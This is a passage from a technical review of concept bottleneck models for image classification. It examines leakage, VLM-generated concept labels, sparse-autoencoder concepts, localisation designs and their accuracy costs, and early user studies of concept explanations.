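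With fewer concepts than features, W_f W_c can reproduce only some probes, and the choice of concepts starts to matter. But the number of concepts needed to avoid this limit may be smaller than the number of features. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) prove that if the features vary in only m independent directions, m random concept directions are almost certain to preserve all the information in them. A label predictor can then reconstruct the features exactly and classify from those. In their experiments on CUB, Elements (a synthetic dataset) and two sets of small photographs, accuracy with random directions approached that of the original network as the number of directions grew. Post-hoc CBMs with real concepts did only marginally better than the same number of random directions.

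Sparsity is the other limit, because a penalty on non-zero weights discourages the exact solution W W_c⁺, which generally gives every class a weight on every concept. De Santis and colleagues measure sparsity by counting the concepts needed to cover 95% of the total absolute contribution to a class's score. In the toy model with species A and B, the contributions to A were 1.8, 0.7 and 0.2. The two largest cover 93%, so the count is three.

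A linear CBM's prediction depends only on the displayed scores, so Tapli and colleagues' claim that it bypasses its bottleneck is misleading. The problem is leakage, because the scores together contain most of the information in the feature vector, whatever their names are.

### Random strings as concepts

In a test on a ResNet-50, Tapli and colleagues replaced the GPT-3 concepts with strings such as "hboxpfschan". A VLM called SAIL scored each image against each string. The linear CBM still reached over 85% accuracy on ImageNet100, as it did with terms from Roman law. A linear probe on the same backbone reached 91.3%.

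To fix this, they compute the concept scores with two layers separated by a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, so the matrices on either side can no longer be multiplied into one. With this change, replacing the GPT-3 concepts with random strings lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points, and results varied more between runs.

The non-linear layer also lowers accuracy when the concepts are relevant. Tapli and colleagues recover part of the lost accuracy by distillation, training the label predictor to also match the class scores of a linear probe on the backbone. An ablation in the supplement to *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* separates the two effects.

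| Concept layer | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Non-linear | 82.3% | 85.6% |

The 25-point drop shows that the names now matter, but leakage may remain. The non-linear model in that comparison was the distilled one, so it still reached about 60% accuracy with random strings, compared with 1% for guessing among 100 classes. A VLM's similarity score for "hboxpfschan" still varies with the image's content, and the label predictor can use that variation.

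Distillation could make this worse because it rewards the label predictor for recovering whatever the probe found in the features, whether or not that information belongs to the named concepts. Tapli and colleagues themselves say that researchers still need to check distilled models for leakage.

### Scoring a concept list before training

Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to judge a concept list in advance. They standardise the VLM scores, take the 100 highest for each image, and convert these into probabilities pⱼ that sum to 1. They then average the entropy, −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ, over the images. The entropy is low if a few concepts fit an image much better than the rest, and is ln 100, or about 4.61, if all 100 fit equally well. A second version averages the scores within each class first.

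With SAIL on ImageNet100, the average was 3.66 for the GPT-3 concepts (equivalent to about 39 equally strong concepts), 4.50 for Roman law (about 90) and 4.57 for random strings (about 96). On CUB the gap was much smaller, with 4.31 for the bird attributes and 4.49 for Roman law.

The measure works less well with other VLMs. With CLIP, the Roman law concepts scored better (lower) than the bird attributes on CUB, 4.42 against 4.46, and were slightly ahead on Places365, a collection of scenes. With FLAIR, they were ahead on both ImageNet100 and Places365. Tapli and colleagues nevertheless describe the separation as clear and consistent across models. Most of these CBMs use CLIP, so a low entropy is weak evidence that a concept list suits the images.

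Even where the measure works, it only tests whether the VLM's scores are concentrated on a few phrases, which could be the wrong ones.

### Which backbone and which VLM

The broadest comparison so far combines four backbones with four VLMs. ResNet-50 is the conventional choice of backbone, DINOv2 and Franca learned from images without labels, and Perception Encoder learned from images paired with text. The VLM supplies only the target scores for the concept layer. Tapli and colleagues report these accuracies on ImageNet100:

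| Backbone | Linear probe | CLIP | SAIL | FLAIR | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.3% | 89.2% | 85.6% | 87.0% | 90.1% |
| DINOv2 | 92.7% | 92.2% | 89.3% | 89.7% | 91.7% |
| Franca | 94.1% | 93.7% | 88.4% | 90.1% | 93.7% |
| Perception Encoder | 96.6% | 95.8% | 93.6% | 93.8% | 96.1% |

Tapli and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters more than the VLM. Changing the backbone with the same VLM moves accuracy by 6 to 8 points, while changing the VLM with the same backbone moves it by about 3 to 5 points.

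These figures measure accuracy rather than grounding. The CBMs mostly rank in the same order as the linear probes, as expected if the concept scores passed most of the features through. SAIL gives the lowest accuracy with every backbone, although it best separated relevant concepts from irrelevant ones. A VLM that helps the model classify may therefore not produce the most meaningful concept scores.

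A natural next step would be to mask body parts in the images given to these 16 models, since the models cover the main kinds of pretraining. This would need a dataset that labels where each part is, such as CUB.

### How well VLM labels match expert labels

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* tests the VLM as a labeller. It uses three datasets that already have concept labels and gives every model the same concept list, so differences between the models come from the labels and the training method. The tasks are to detect a red pill-shaped object in the synthetic Shapes3D images (42 concepts), to predict a celebrity's gender in CelebA (39 concepts), and to identify the species in CUB (112 concepts).

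The researchers first compared the VLMs' labels with the existing ones. Grounding DINO finds objects that match a phrase and draws boxes around them, and LLaVA answers questions about an image. Precision is the share of the concepts a VLM assigns that are correct, and recall is the share of the true concepts that it assigns. Both are averages over concepts and images.

| Labeller | Shapes3D precision / recall | CelebA precision / recall | CUB precision / recall |
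|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The poor results on Shapes3D are surprising because its concepts are simple colours and shapes. The researchers suspect that the synthetic images differ too much from the VLMs' training data.

Grounding DINO's 0.97 on CUB is somewhat suspicious, because an annotator that reported only what each photograph shows should not match CUB's class-level labels so closely. The procedure of VLG-CBM, the model that uses Grounding DINO, may explain the match. De Santis and colleagues point out that the original version of VLG-CBM checks for a concept only in images of the classes to which a language model assigned it, which builds class information into the labels.

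The researchers then trained CBMs on each kind of label and averaged five runs. Each cell in the table shows the F1 score for the class, followed by the AUC for the concepts.

| Model and source of labels | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM, existing labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| CBM with LLaVA labels | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |
| LaBo, CLIP | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
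| Label-free CBM, CLIP | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM, Grounding DINO | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

An AUC well below 0.5 would normally mean that the scores are reversed, so the concept figures are safer as a ranking than as absolute values. On CUB, the label-free CBM identifies species as well as the ordinary CBM does, but its concepts are far worse. The label-free model's backbone had already learned to classify CUB's species, so its features contained the information the task needed. LaBo had no such backbone, which the researchers blame for its low F1 score of 0.27.

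The length of the concept list may also explain part of LaBo's result. LaBo's developers reported 81% accuracy on CUB with a much longer list, and original evaluations of these models used up to ten thousand concepts. The researchers suggest that a longer list preserves more information about the class even if the concepts are meaningless, which fits the linearity argument.

The researchers measured leakage by comparing how well irrelevant concepts' predicted scores and their true values predict the class. On CelebA, VLG-CBM scored 0.92 out of 1 and the ordinary CBM scored 0.41. On CUB, the models with VLM labels scored only 0.01 or 0.02, below the ordinary CBM's 0.10. These low scores don't show that the concepts are free of leakage, because the measure counts only cases where the predicted scores do better than the true values. Once enough of CUB's class-level labels are included, they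 identify the species so well that predicted scores can do little better.

### Where unfaithful concept directions come from

Schmalwasser and colleagues call concept scores faithful if they predict the true concepts as accurately as possible on the task's images. This requirement is narrower than grounding, since scores could meet it by using correlated evidence, but a model that fails it cannot explain its predictions.

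Their main experiment uses Elements, in which each object has a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square. The task is to classify a single object as one of 36 kinds. The backbone is a small network that learned to recognise objects in pictures containing several of them. It is frozen and identical in every model, so any difference between the models comes from the concept data or labels and how the concept layer learns from them.

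For each model, the researchers compared two label predictors. One learned from the model's own concept scores. The other, an ideal predictor, applied the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes, so it could succeed only if the scores measured the concepts they were named after.

| Source of the concept scores | Concept accuracy on the task | Learned label predictor | Ideal label predictor |
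|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, task images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, several objects that all share the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| True labels, several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| True labels, abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% random label noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Task images, CLIP labels | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, DINOv3 labels | 58% | 100% | 78% |
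| Task images, Grounding DINO labels | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The third column doesn't show the problem. With Grounding DINO's labels, the learned predictor is perfect, while the ideal predictor barely beats the 2.8% accuracy of guessing. Grounding DINO often failed to detect the concepts. Most concepts are absent from any one object, so a model that rarely reports one can still have 85% concept accuracy.

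The abstract patterns illustrate the first source of error, which is a difference between the images that teach the concept and the images of the task. "Striped" means the same in both, but the backbone may represent a sheet of stripes differently from a striped square. Schmalwasser and colleagues adapt a bound from learning theory:

error on the task ≤ error on the concept images + ½d + smaller terms

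Here d measures how different the two sets of images are. To estimate it, they train a classifier on the backbone's features to tell the sets apart and calculate d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the classifier's error rate. If the classifier can only guess, ε is 0.5 and d is 0. If it is wrong 5% of the time, d is 1.8. The estimate's correlation with the actual loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 in a comparison of CUB with Broden. The estimate is useful because it requires no concept labels for the task images, but it assumes that a concept such as "beak" means the same thing in both datasets.

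The second source of error is systematic mistakes by the VLM. Suppose a VLM reports "boat" whenever it sees water. The backbone has features for water, so the concept layer learns to use them, and the "boat" score becomes a water detector. For standard linear concept layers, the researchers show that training on VLM labels gives the same optimum as training on true labels if the average of

(VLM label − true label) × feature

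is zero for every concept and every feature. Wrong labels do no harm in that case, because the mistakes are unrelated to anything the backbone represents.

They give the model with 25% label noise as an example, but random flips don't quite meet the condition. A flip can only lower the label of a present concept and raise the label of an absent one, so the mistakes depend on the concept. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the average label is 0.75 for images with the concept and 0.25 for images without it. The ideal scores move towards 0.5 but stay on the correct side of it, which probably explains why this model did so well.

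All three VLMs made mistakes that correlated with the backbone's features, both on Elements and for the 50 CUB concepts the researchers examined. The researchers suggest ranking VLMs by the average strength of this correlation, which was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Grounding DINO ranks best because its correlation is the weakest, but its labels produced by far the worst result with the ideal predictor. The size of the errors and whether a model ever labels the concept as present also matter.

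### Concepts from the backbone's own features

Instead of choosing concept names and looking for matching features, several recent methods find the features first and name them afterwards. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the backbone's feature vector a as a longer list of values h and then reconstructs a from it:

h = ReLU(W₁(a − b₁) + b₂), â = W₂h + b₁

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the values in h, so that only a few are active for any image. Ideally, each value then responds to one recognisable thing.

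To build a CBM from these values, De Santis and colleagues first show GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activate a value, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that don't, and ask it for a name. GPT-4.1 then marks the named concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images. Finally, they train a new concept layer on the frozen backbone with those labels, and a sparse linear layer to predict the class. They don't use the autoencoder's values directly as concept scores because they regard each name as only a hypothesis about what the value represents.

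They compared methods at the same sparsity, with about five concepts accounting for 95% of each class score. They also changed VLG-CBM to check every concept on every image, except on ImageNet, where this was impractical.

| Model | CUB | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Concepts from the backbone | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, modified | 69.1% | 64.6% | – |
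| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |

Replacing the concept names with random words as a control helps to interpret the gain. On CUB, real concepts did better than random words when each prediction used about three to five concepts. With ten or more, the two did about equally well, so the names again made little difference. With random words and only one or two concepts per prediction, the original VLG-CBM matched the unrestricted network's accuracy. If a concept can be positive only on photographs of one species, learning the concept is almost the same as learning the species.

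The new concept layer also predicted its own concepts on CUB with an AUC of 90%, compared with 62% for the modified VLG-CBM, but each model had different concepts and a different annotator. De Santis and colleagues note that the result shows the labels are consistent and learnable, not that the model learned the concepts as intended.

Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, apply the same idea to CLIP. A multimodal language model names the autoencoder's features, and a language model removes names that are not visual or that describe the background. An algorithm then picks the concepts whose text vectors best reconstruct CLIP's image vectors. For each image, the method writes the vector I as a weighted sum of a few concept vectors cⱼ plus a remainder:

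I = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ + ε

It discards the remainder and uses the weights wⱼ as the concept scores. Average accuracy over 11 datasets was 87.0%, compared with 87.4% for a linear probe on CLIP and 85.7% for LaBo.

That small gap is impressive, but it is poor evidence that the concepts are right. The algorithm is designed to find concept vectors that cover the feature space, and when they do, a linear CBM can imitate any probe. Using only a few concepts per image limits this. However, a concept gets a large weight because it helps reconstruct the image's vector, which it might do without being visible in the photograph.

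In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) aim for short concept lists and don't need a backbone with a matching text encoder. They apply the autoencoder to individual image patches and train an ordinary classifier as a teacher. In each round, they find the images on which the current CBM disagrees most with the teacher, and the regions that the teacher uses but the CBM doesn't. They then add the concept from those regions that best accounts for the difference. They name the selected concepts last, when there are few enough for a person to check.

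Naming features after extracting them avoids one kind of mismatch, because the model doesn't have to produce a "curved beak" score from a backbone that has no feature for curved beaks. But it cannot make the features better grounded. If a backbone represents pelicans and open water together, an autoencoder may extract the two as one feature, and a language model shown ten pictures of pelicans may name it "long bill". In one of De Santis and colleagues' skin-lesion models, some names referred to skin tone, apparently because GPT-4.1 overinterpreted the highlighting around a mole.

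Stammer and colleagues warn that a predictor may rely on a well-named concept for the wrong reason, and De Santis and colleagues say the field still lacks a systematic way to detect concepts learned through spurious correlations. The masking tests on CUB could resolve part of this problem. If backbone features improve grounding as well as naming, covering the bill should lower a "long bill" score more in these models than in a label-free CBM on the same backbone.

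## Which designs tie concepts to image evidence, and what do they cost?

Raman and colleagues tested ordinary CBMs on birds and found that masking the body part a concept describes barely changed the concept's score. Other researchers have tried to build CBMs whose scores do respond to such masking. Almost all of their designs encourage locality without guaranteeing it, so pixels outside the right region can still change a concept score. Even with a BagNet, whose features each depend on one small patch, the model can still use the wrong patch.

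A score is weaker evidence if training acted directly on the maps it is computed from, as with Huang and colleagues' keypoint score. Their blackout test is better evidence because the model was not trained to pass it.

### Training a score to come from the right place

*Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out an implicit assumption behind CBMs, that a concept's representation locates the concept as well as detecting it. Jeon, Lee and colleagues try to make this true without location labels in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025). Their concept list comes from GPT-4o. On CUB, they start from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and train the whole network alongside a set of prototypes, one learned vector per concept.

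- CLIP compares each patch in a seven-by-seven grid with every concept. Only the seven best-matching concepts stay in play for that patch.
- An extra classifier predicts the species from the prototypes of those concepts, weighted by how closely each prototype matches the backbone's features at that position. This teaches a prototype to resemble the patches that CLIP associates with its concept.
- The similarity between a prototype and the features at every position gives a target map Mₖ for concept k. A location loss pulls the evidence for the concept score towards this map.

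The model averages its features over all positions and applies a linear layer, so each concept score is a sum of contributions Vₖ(h, w) from the positions, plus a constant. The location loss is

Σₖ KL(softmax(Vₖ) ‖ softmax(Mₖ))

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are. The softmax turns each map into shares that sum to 1, so adding the same amount to Vₖ at every position changes nothing. The loss therefore controls where the evidence for a concept lies but not how high its score is. Training uses no concept labels either, which leaves the class loss free to adjust the scores and put class information into them.

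Jeon and colleagues marked the centre of each body part in 300 CUB photographs and drew a box around each part. They compared their model with a label-free CBM and with VLG-CBM, which is trained on labels from the Grounding DINO detector.

| Test on CUB | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM | Jeon and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part's centre lies in the highlighted area | 65.3% | 53.8% | 72.4% |
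| Overlap between highlighted area and box | 28.3% | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| Share of the box that is highlighted | 37.6% | 30.6% | 51.2% |
| Concept score kept after deleting the box (lower is better) | 87.2% | 90.4% | 79.3% |

The first three rows use Grad-CAM, which in this architecture gives the map V with its negative values set to zero. Training adjusted almost the same quantity, so these rows are weak evidence. The overlap, which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover, was also barely higher than the label-free CBM's. But much more of the box was highlighted, so the highlighted areas must have grown, by about 75% on a rough calculation from the averages. A larger area will contain the part's centre more often whatever the model has learned. On photographs of cars, the overlap rose from 18% to 30%, so that improvement is more convincing.

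In the deletion test, Jeon and colleagues set the pixels in the box to zero and measured how much of the concept score remained. The label-free CBM kept 87% of its score and VLG-CBM kept 90%. The new model kept 79%, which is better but still most of the score. No loss trained it to pass this test. The test lacks a control in which an unrelated part is deleted, so we can't tell how much of the drop is specific to the right part. Some of the difference between models may also come from training the backbone, which the two comparison models kept frozen.

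Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their model inherits CLIP's biases and that CLIP is not optimised for detailed concepts. *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports that a CBM built directly on CLIP's scores had a species accuracy of 75.8% on the bird dataset CUB, but a concept accuracy of only 24.4%.

*Show and Tell* (2025) also gets locations from CLIP, but it draws a red circle around each region instead of cutting it out. CLIP scores each circled photograph against every concept, and a layer on a pretrained backbone learns to reproduce the resulting maps. The circle preserves context, which should help CLIP tell a wing from a tail, but it also lets the rest of the bird influence a score meant to describe one region.

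### Building the class map from concept maps

*SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds maps to the model itself. A frozen backbone, either CLIP or a ResNet-18, supplies features at each position. A 1×1 convolution, which applies the same linear layer at every position, turns these features into one map per concept. The map for a class is the sum of the concept maps, each multiplied by the label predictor's weight for that concept. Training uses a class loss, concept labels and a penalty that makes the maps sparse.

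This ties the class map to the concept maps, but it doesn't tie the concept scores to the right pixels. The model computes each score by combining the maps with a summary of the whole image, and CLIP's transformer has already mixed information across positions before the convolution.

The main test of SL-CBM uses RIVAL-10, about 26,000 photographs in ten classes with outlines for 18 attributes. The training losses don't use these outlines, so the test is independent of training. The closest competitor is CSS, the method from *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*. SL-CBM's concept maps overlapped the outlines by 16.2%, compared with 17.1% for CSS. But 44.6% of the area SL-CBM highlighted fell inside the outlines, compared with 39.3% for CSS.

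Zhang and colleagues say their model beats the others in locality, but it does so on only one of their three overlap measures for concepts. That comparison is also uneven, because CSS's maps came from Grad-CAM, which the researchers themselves call unreliable on this backbone. The overlap for SL-CBM's class maps was just 0.14%. If that figure is right, the class maps barely overlap the objects they are supposed to explain.

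### Labels from an object detector

*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) changes how concepts are labeled but otherwise works like a label-free CBM. It prompts a language model for visual features of each class, then uses Grounding DINO to look for them in that class's training images. A concept counts as present if the detector draws a box for it with sufficient confidence. The method drops concepts that never get a box, which removes suggestions such as "loud music".

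The box locations are used only in an extra training step, in which the researchers crop some photographs to a randomly chosen box and label each crop with that box's concept alone. This should discourage the concept layer from relying on the rest of the bird. But at test time the layer receives features of the whole photograph, so it can still use the other parts. The deletion test suggests that it does, since VLG-CBM kept more of its score than the label-free CBM, despite learning from boxes.

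The labels contain mistakes. Srivastava and colleagues measured a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.97 for Grounding DINO on CUB. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* reported a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90, so label quality seems to depend heavily on how researchers use the detector.

VLG-CBM was also no more accurate than an ordinary network when the background changed. Both scored 69.83% on Waterbirds, which puts CUB birds on other backgrounds. Koh and colleagues' CBMs beat the standard model in a similar test, but those CBMs had backbones fine-tuned on concepts. VLG-CBM leaves its backbone frozen, so it keeps whatever mixture of bird and background features the backbone learned.

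### The number of effective concepts

Srivastava and colleagues also introduced a measure of sparsity, the number of effective concepts (NEC). It is the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for each class:

NEC = (1/C) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1{Wᵢⱼ ≠ 0}

C is the number of classes, and Wᵢⱼ is the weight of concept j for class i. In the toy model, species A and B each use all three concepts, so the NEC is 3.

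Limiting this number is meant to stop random concepts from standing in for the backbone's features. Schmalwasser and colleagues' proof covers the case with enough random concepts for an exact copy, and Srivastava and colleagues bound the error when there are fewer. If a concept layer with random weights computes k scores from d features, a linear label predictor on those scores can copy a linear classifier w on the original features with an expected squared error of at most

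λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²

where λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The bound falls steadily as the number of random concepts grows and reaches zero when k equals d. Allowing only a few concepts per class should make this kind of copying much harder.

The table shows class accuracy when the NEC is 5. The random model's concept layer is untrained.

| Dataset and backbone | Random concepts | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
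|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, CLIP ResNet-50 | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 trained on CUB | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |

With CLIP features, random concepts do badly on CUB, as intended. But they reach 68.9%, well above the label-free CBM, on a backbone trained to classify CUB's species. When the features already separate the classes, five meaningless combinations of them are enough to recognise most birds. A low NEC therefore doesn't rule out leakage, and how well it limits leakage depends on what the backbone learned beforehand.

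A low NEC makes short explanations more complete. Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each class and checked how many predictions changed. For VLG-CBM, already trained with an NEC of 5, 0.12% changed, compared with 49% for a label-free CBM and 81% for LaBo, both trained without a limit on NEC. A user who reads only the top five concepts of those two models may miss the ones that decided the prediction. The NEC doesn't show whether any of the five scores is based on the right evidence.

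### Image regions as concepts

Prasse, Knab and colleagues (2025), in *DCBM*, start from pieces of images instead of a list of phrases. Segmentation and detection models, such as Segment Anything and Grounding DINO, cut regions out of the training photographs. CLIP turns each region into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups similar vectors, usually into 2,048 clusters. The centre of each cluster, cⱼ, becomes a concept, which the researchers name afterwards by finding the closest English word in CLIP's shared space. The score of a new image x is

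aⱼ(x) = f(x)·cⱼ / ‖cⱼ‖²

where f(x) is CLIP's vector for the whole image. A sparse linear layer predicts the class from these scores.

Each concept is built from image regions, but its score on a new photograph is computed from the whole image. A cluster of cropped bills may therefore score high because the whole image, including the water, resembles pictures of pelicans. The design makes it easier to see what a concept was built from and to delete concepts such as "stone" before training, but it does not constrain where in the image the evidence for a score lies.

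Prasse and colleagues test localisation with Grad-CAM and the Grid Pointing Game, which places images of several classes in a grid and checks whether the evidence falls in the right image. They conclude that the concepts can be localised. The test is independent because the model isn't trained to pass it, but it is too coarse to show whether a concept responds to the right part of an object. For example, a "long bill" concept that responded to the whole pelican would pass.

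### Pictures that a user can check

Another approach lets people inspect what the model treats as an example of each concept. In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026), a selector compares each part of an image with a set of learned prototypes and picks the most similar one. An image decoder draws that prototype, and a concept decoder gives its concepts, which the model assigns to the image part. Because the prototypes are finite in number, a person can look through all of them in a table and check whether the one labelled "red wing" shows a red wing.

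This makes some leakage visible. If the selector puts all its probability on one prototype and assigns wings of species P and Q to the same one, both wings must get the same red-wing score. A model can give them 0.9 and 0.7 only by using two prototypes, which would appear in the table as two red wings with different scores. If the selector spreads its probability over several prototypes, the mixture could still carry hidden information.

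The design comes closer to guaranteeing locality than the others if the selector reads each segmented part separately, because other parts then can't affect the choice. That guarantee depends on the quality of the segmentation, and it doesn't cover grounding. A prototype that shows a curved yellow bill might match birds by the bill's colour rather than its shape. The model also needs both segmented parts and concept labels. The paper suggests that a VLM can provide the labels, but this is risky because VLMs made mistakes on Elements and CUB.

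In *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) generate a new picture for each concept and image. Their backbone is a StyleGAN, a network that produces images from a list of numbers called a latent code. They train it on the medical images themselves, together with an encoder that finds the code for a given image. Linear layers compute the concept scores from the code.

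To show where a concept lies, the researchers shift the code in the direction that raises or lowers its score and generate the image again. The difference at each pixel, averaged over the three colour channels, is

D(x, y) = ⅓ Σ |I_shifted(x, y) − I_original(x, y)|

They repeat this with shifts of several sizes, keep roughly the 5% of pixels that change most each time, and highlight the pixels kept at least five times.

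On photographs of skin lesions, the model's average F1 score for concepts was 63%, the same as for a model trained with location annotations. On CheXpert chest X-rays, it was 39%, the same as for a plain CBM. These scores are modest, but they suggest that a concept predictor can match the usual designs without a backbone trained to classify images.

The evidence for better grounding is much weaker. Fang and colleagues present example pictures but no overlap scores, even though their skin-lesion dataset includes location annotations. Their maps look more precise than Grad-CAM's partly because the 5% cut-off keeps them small, regardless of what the model learned. The pictures also show what the generator changes when the score changes, which may differ from the evidence that produced the score. Since the encoder processes the whole image, the design does not guarantee locality.

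### Test sets with outlined parts

CUB marks each body part with a single point, which allows only a crude check of a map. *Rounded or Streamlined Head?*, a CVPR 2026 paper, introduces two test sets built from photographs in which people had outlined the parts.

PartAttrImageNet takes 40 object classes from PartImageNet; 25 appear in training and 15 only in testing. PartAttrCUB covers 70 CUB species and eight body parts. GPT-5 generated the bird descriptions, such as "crisp white forehead plane", and the researchers attached each one to a group of species whose parts look alike. The outlines show exactly where a part is, but the descriptions are still class-level labels.

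The paper's own CBM compares image patches with concept descriptions, refines the resulting maps, and uses an object mask to suppress the background. Unseen classes are a fairer test of the modules that do this than the training classes, whose outlined parts the modules learned from. The table shows how much the maps overlap with the correct regions in the hardest setting, where the model gets no help finding the object.

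| Backbone | ImageNet parts, seen classes | ImageNet parts, unseen classes | Bird parts, seen classes | Bird parts, unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 46.9% | 15.1% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| DINOv2 with text | 56.4% | 21.8% | 6.0% | 4.9% |
| DINOv3 with text | 49.8% | 25.8% | 30.2% | 28.5% |
| Paper's method on CLIP | 44.1% | 29.9% | 19.5% | 22.9% |
| Paper's method on DINO | 50.9% | 14.3% | 32.4% | 0.5% |

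The paper concludes that DINO backbones generally locate parts better than CLIP, because CLIP's pretraining matches whole images with whole captions. The ImageNet results support this. On birds, DINOv3 does much better than CLIP but DINOv2 does worse, so self-supervised pretraining alone doesn't predict the result.

One of the paper's main claims also appears to rest on an arithmetic error. In an easier setting, the paper reports a combined score of 57.8% for its method on DINO across seen and unseen ImageNet classes, the best of the methods compared. This score should be the harmonic mean of the two reported figures, 74.0% and 39.7%, but that mean is 51.7%, which is below the 56.0% for DINOv3 with text.

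### What the designs cost

A design's loss of accuracy is easiest to judge against a model with the same backbone and no concept layer. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) make this comparison in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* for VLG-CBM and DCBM on CLIP's ResNet-50, using a linear probe as the model without a concept layer. The figures in the other rows come from the papers that introduced the designs, except SL-CBM's reference accuracy, which Aysel and colleagues measured for a ResNet-18 trained on CUB.

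| Design | Backbone | Accuracy on CUB | Without concepts | What it needs besides class labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues' model | ResNet-50 | 75.2% | 78.3% | CLIP scores for patches |
| VLG-CBM, NEC of 5 | ResNet-18 | 75.8% | 76.7% | Boxes from a detector |
| VLG-CBM | CLIP ResNet-50 | 68.0% | 67.4% | Boxes from a detector |
| DCBM | CLIP ResNet-50 | 59.8% | 67.4% | Regions from a segmenter or detector |
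| SL-CBM | ResNet-18 | 60.9% | 75.4% | Concept labels |

On the 11 datasets that Zhao and colleagues tested, VLG-CBM's accuracy averaged 0.4 points below the linear probe's, and DCBM's averaged 5.7 points below it. VLG-CBM loses so little accuracy partly because of the class information that De Santis and colleagues noticed in its labels. SL-CBM's loss of about 14 points is less certain because the two accuracy figures being compared come from different papers.

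*Rounded or Streamlined Head?* gives the clearest example of trading accuracy for better localisation. With CLIP, its method raised the overlap on unseen bird species from 7.8% to 22.9%, but species accuracy on CUB, with ten concepts per class, fell from 67.8% to 63.3%. The method also required outlined parts for thousands of training images. With DINO, it reduced the overlap, and accuracy fell from 76.9% to 48.4%.

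## Do concept explanations help people understand and correct the model?

Researchers can measure leakage and grounding without involving users, but those measurements don't show whether the concepts help people. A radiologist may ignore a faithful explanation because it lists too many findings, and a birder may identify the right species using a "curved beak" score that the model computed from the tail. Studies with people can test whether users learn to predict what a model will do, rely on it when they should, and improve its answers with their corrections.

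### One classifier, two explanations

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained the same scene classifier using two "probe datasets", which are collections of images with concept labels. For each dataset, they fitted a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the true concept labels. The most important concepts for an ice-hockey arena included grandstand, goal and ice rink when they used ADE20k, but were plaything and road when they used Pascal.

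The classifier was the same, so the difference came from the images and labels. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. A method that names individual neurons after the concepts that activate them was just as unstable, giving very different names to 60 of 123 neurons, including one it called "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also compared concept directions like those in a post-hoc CBM. The two directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, although both detected the concept well. This is weaker evidence of a conflict, because very different directions in a space of hundreds of features can still give similar scores on real photographs. They recommend using probe images that resemble the classifier's training images.

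### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

If the explanation for the prediction "bathroom" lists a toilet and a shower, a user will assume that the model detected those objects first. To check whether this is plausible, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted linear classifiers for the concepts on frozen features from an ImageNet ResNet-18. They measured average precision, which summarises how many detections are correct at different thresholds, and adjusted it as if all concepts and classes were equally rare. Bathroom scored 43.3%, higher than toilet (39.9%) and shower (18.8%). On CUB, the median was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

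The 2.3% looks worse than it is, because the adjustment treats every concept as present in only one image in 200. At that rate, a detector that finds half the true cases and raises a false alarm on 10% of the other images has a precision of about 2.5%. But the gap may help explain why concept scores so often depend on the species.

### How many concepts people can handle

For the user study, Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants marked which concepts they saw in a photograph, and the interface calculated scores for four possible scenes from their answers. The researchers checked whether the highest score matched the classifier's prediction. Another group saw example images of each scene instead of concepts.

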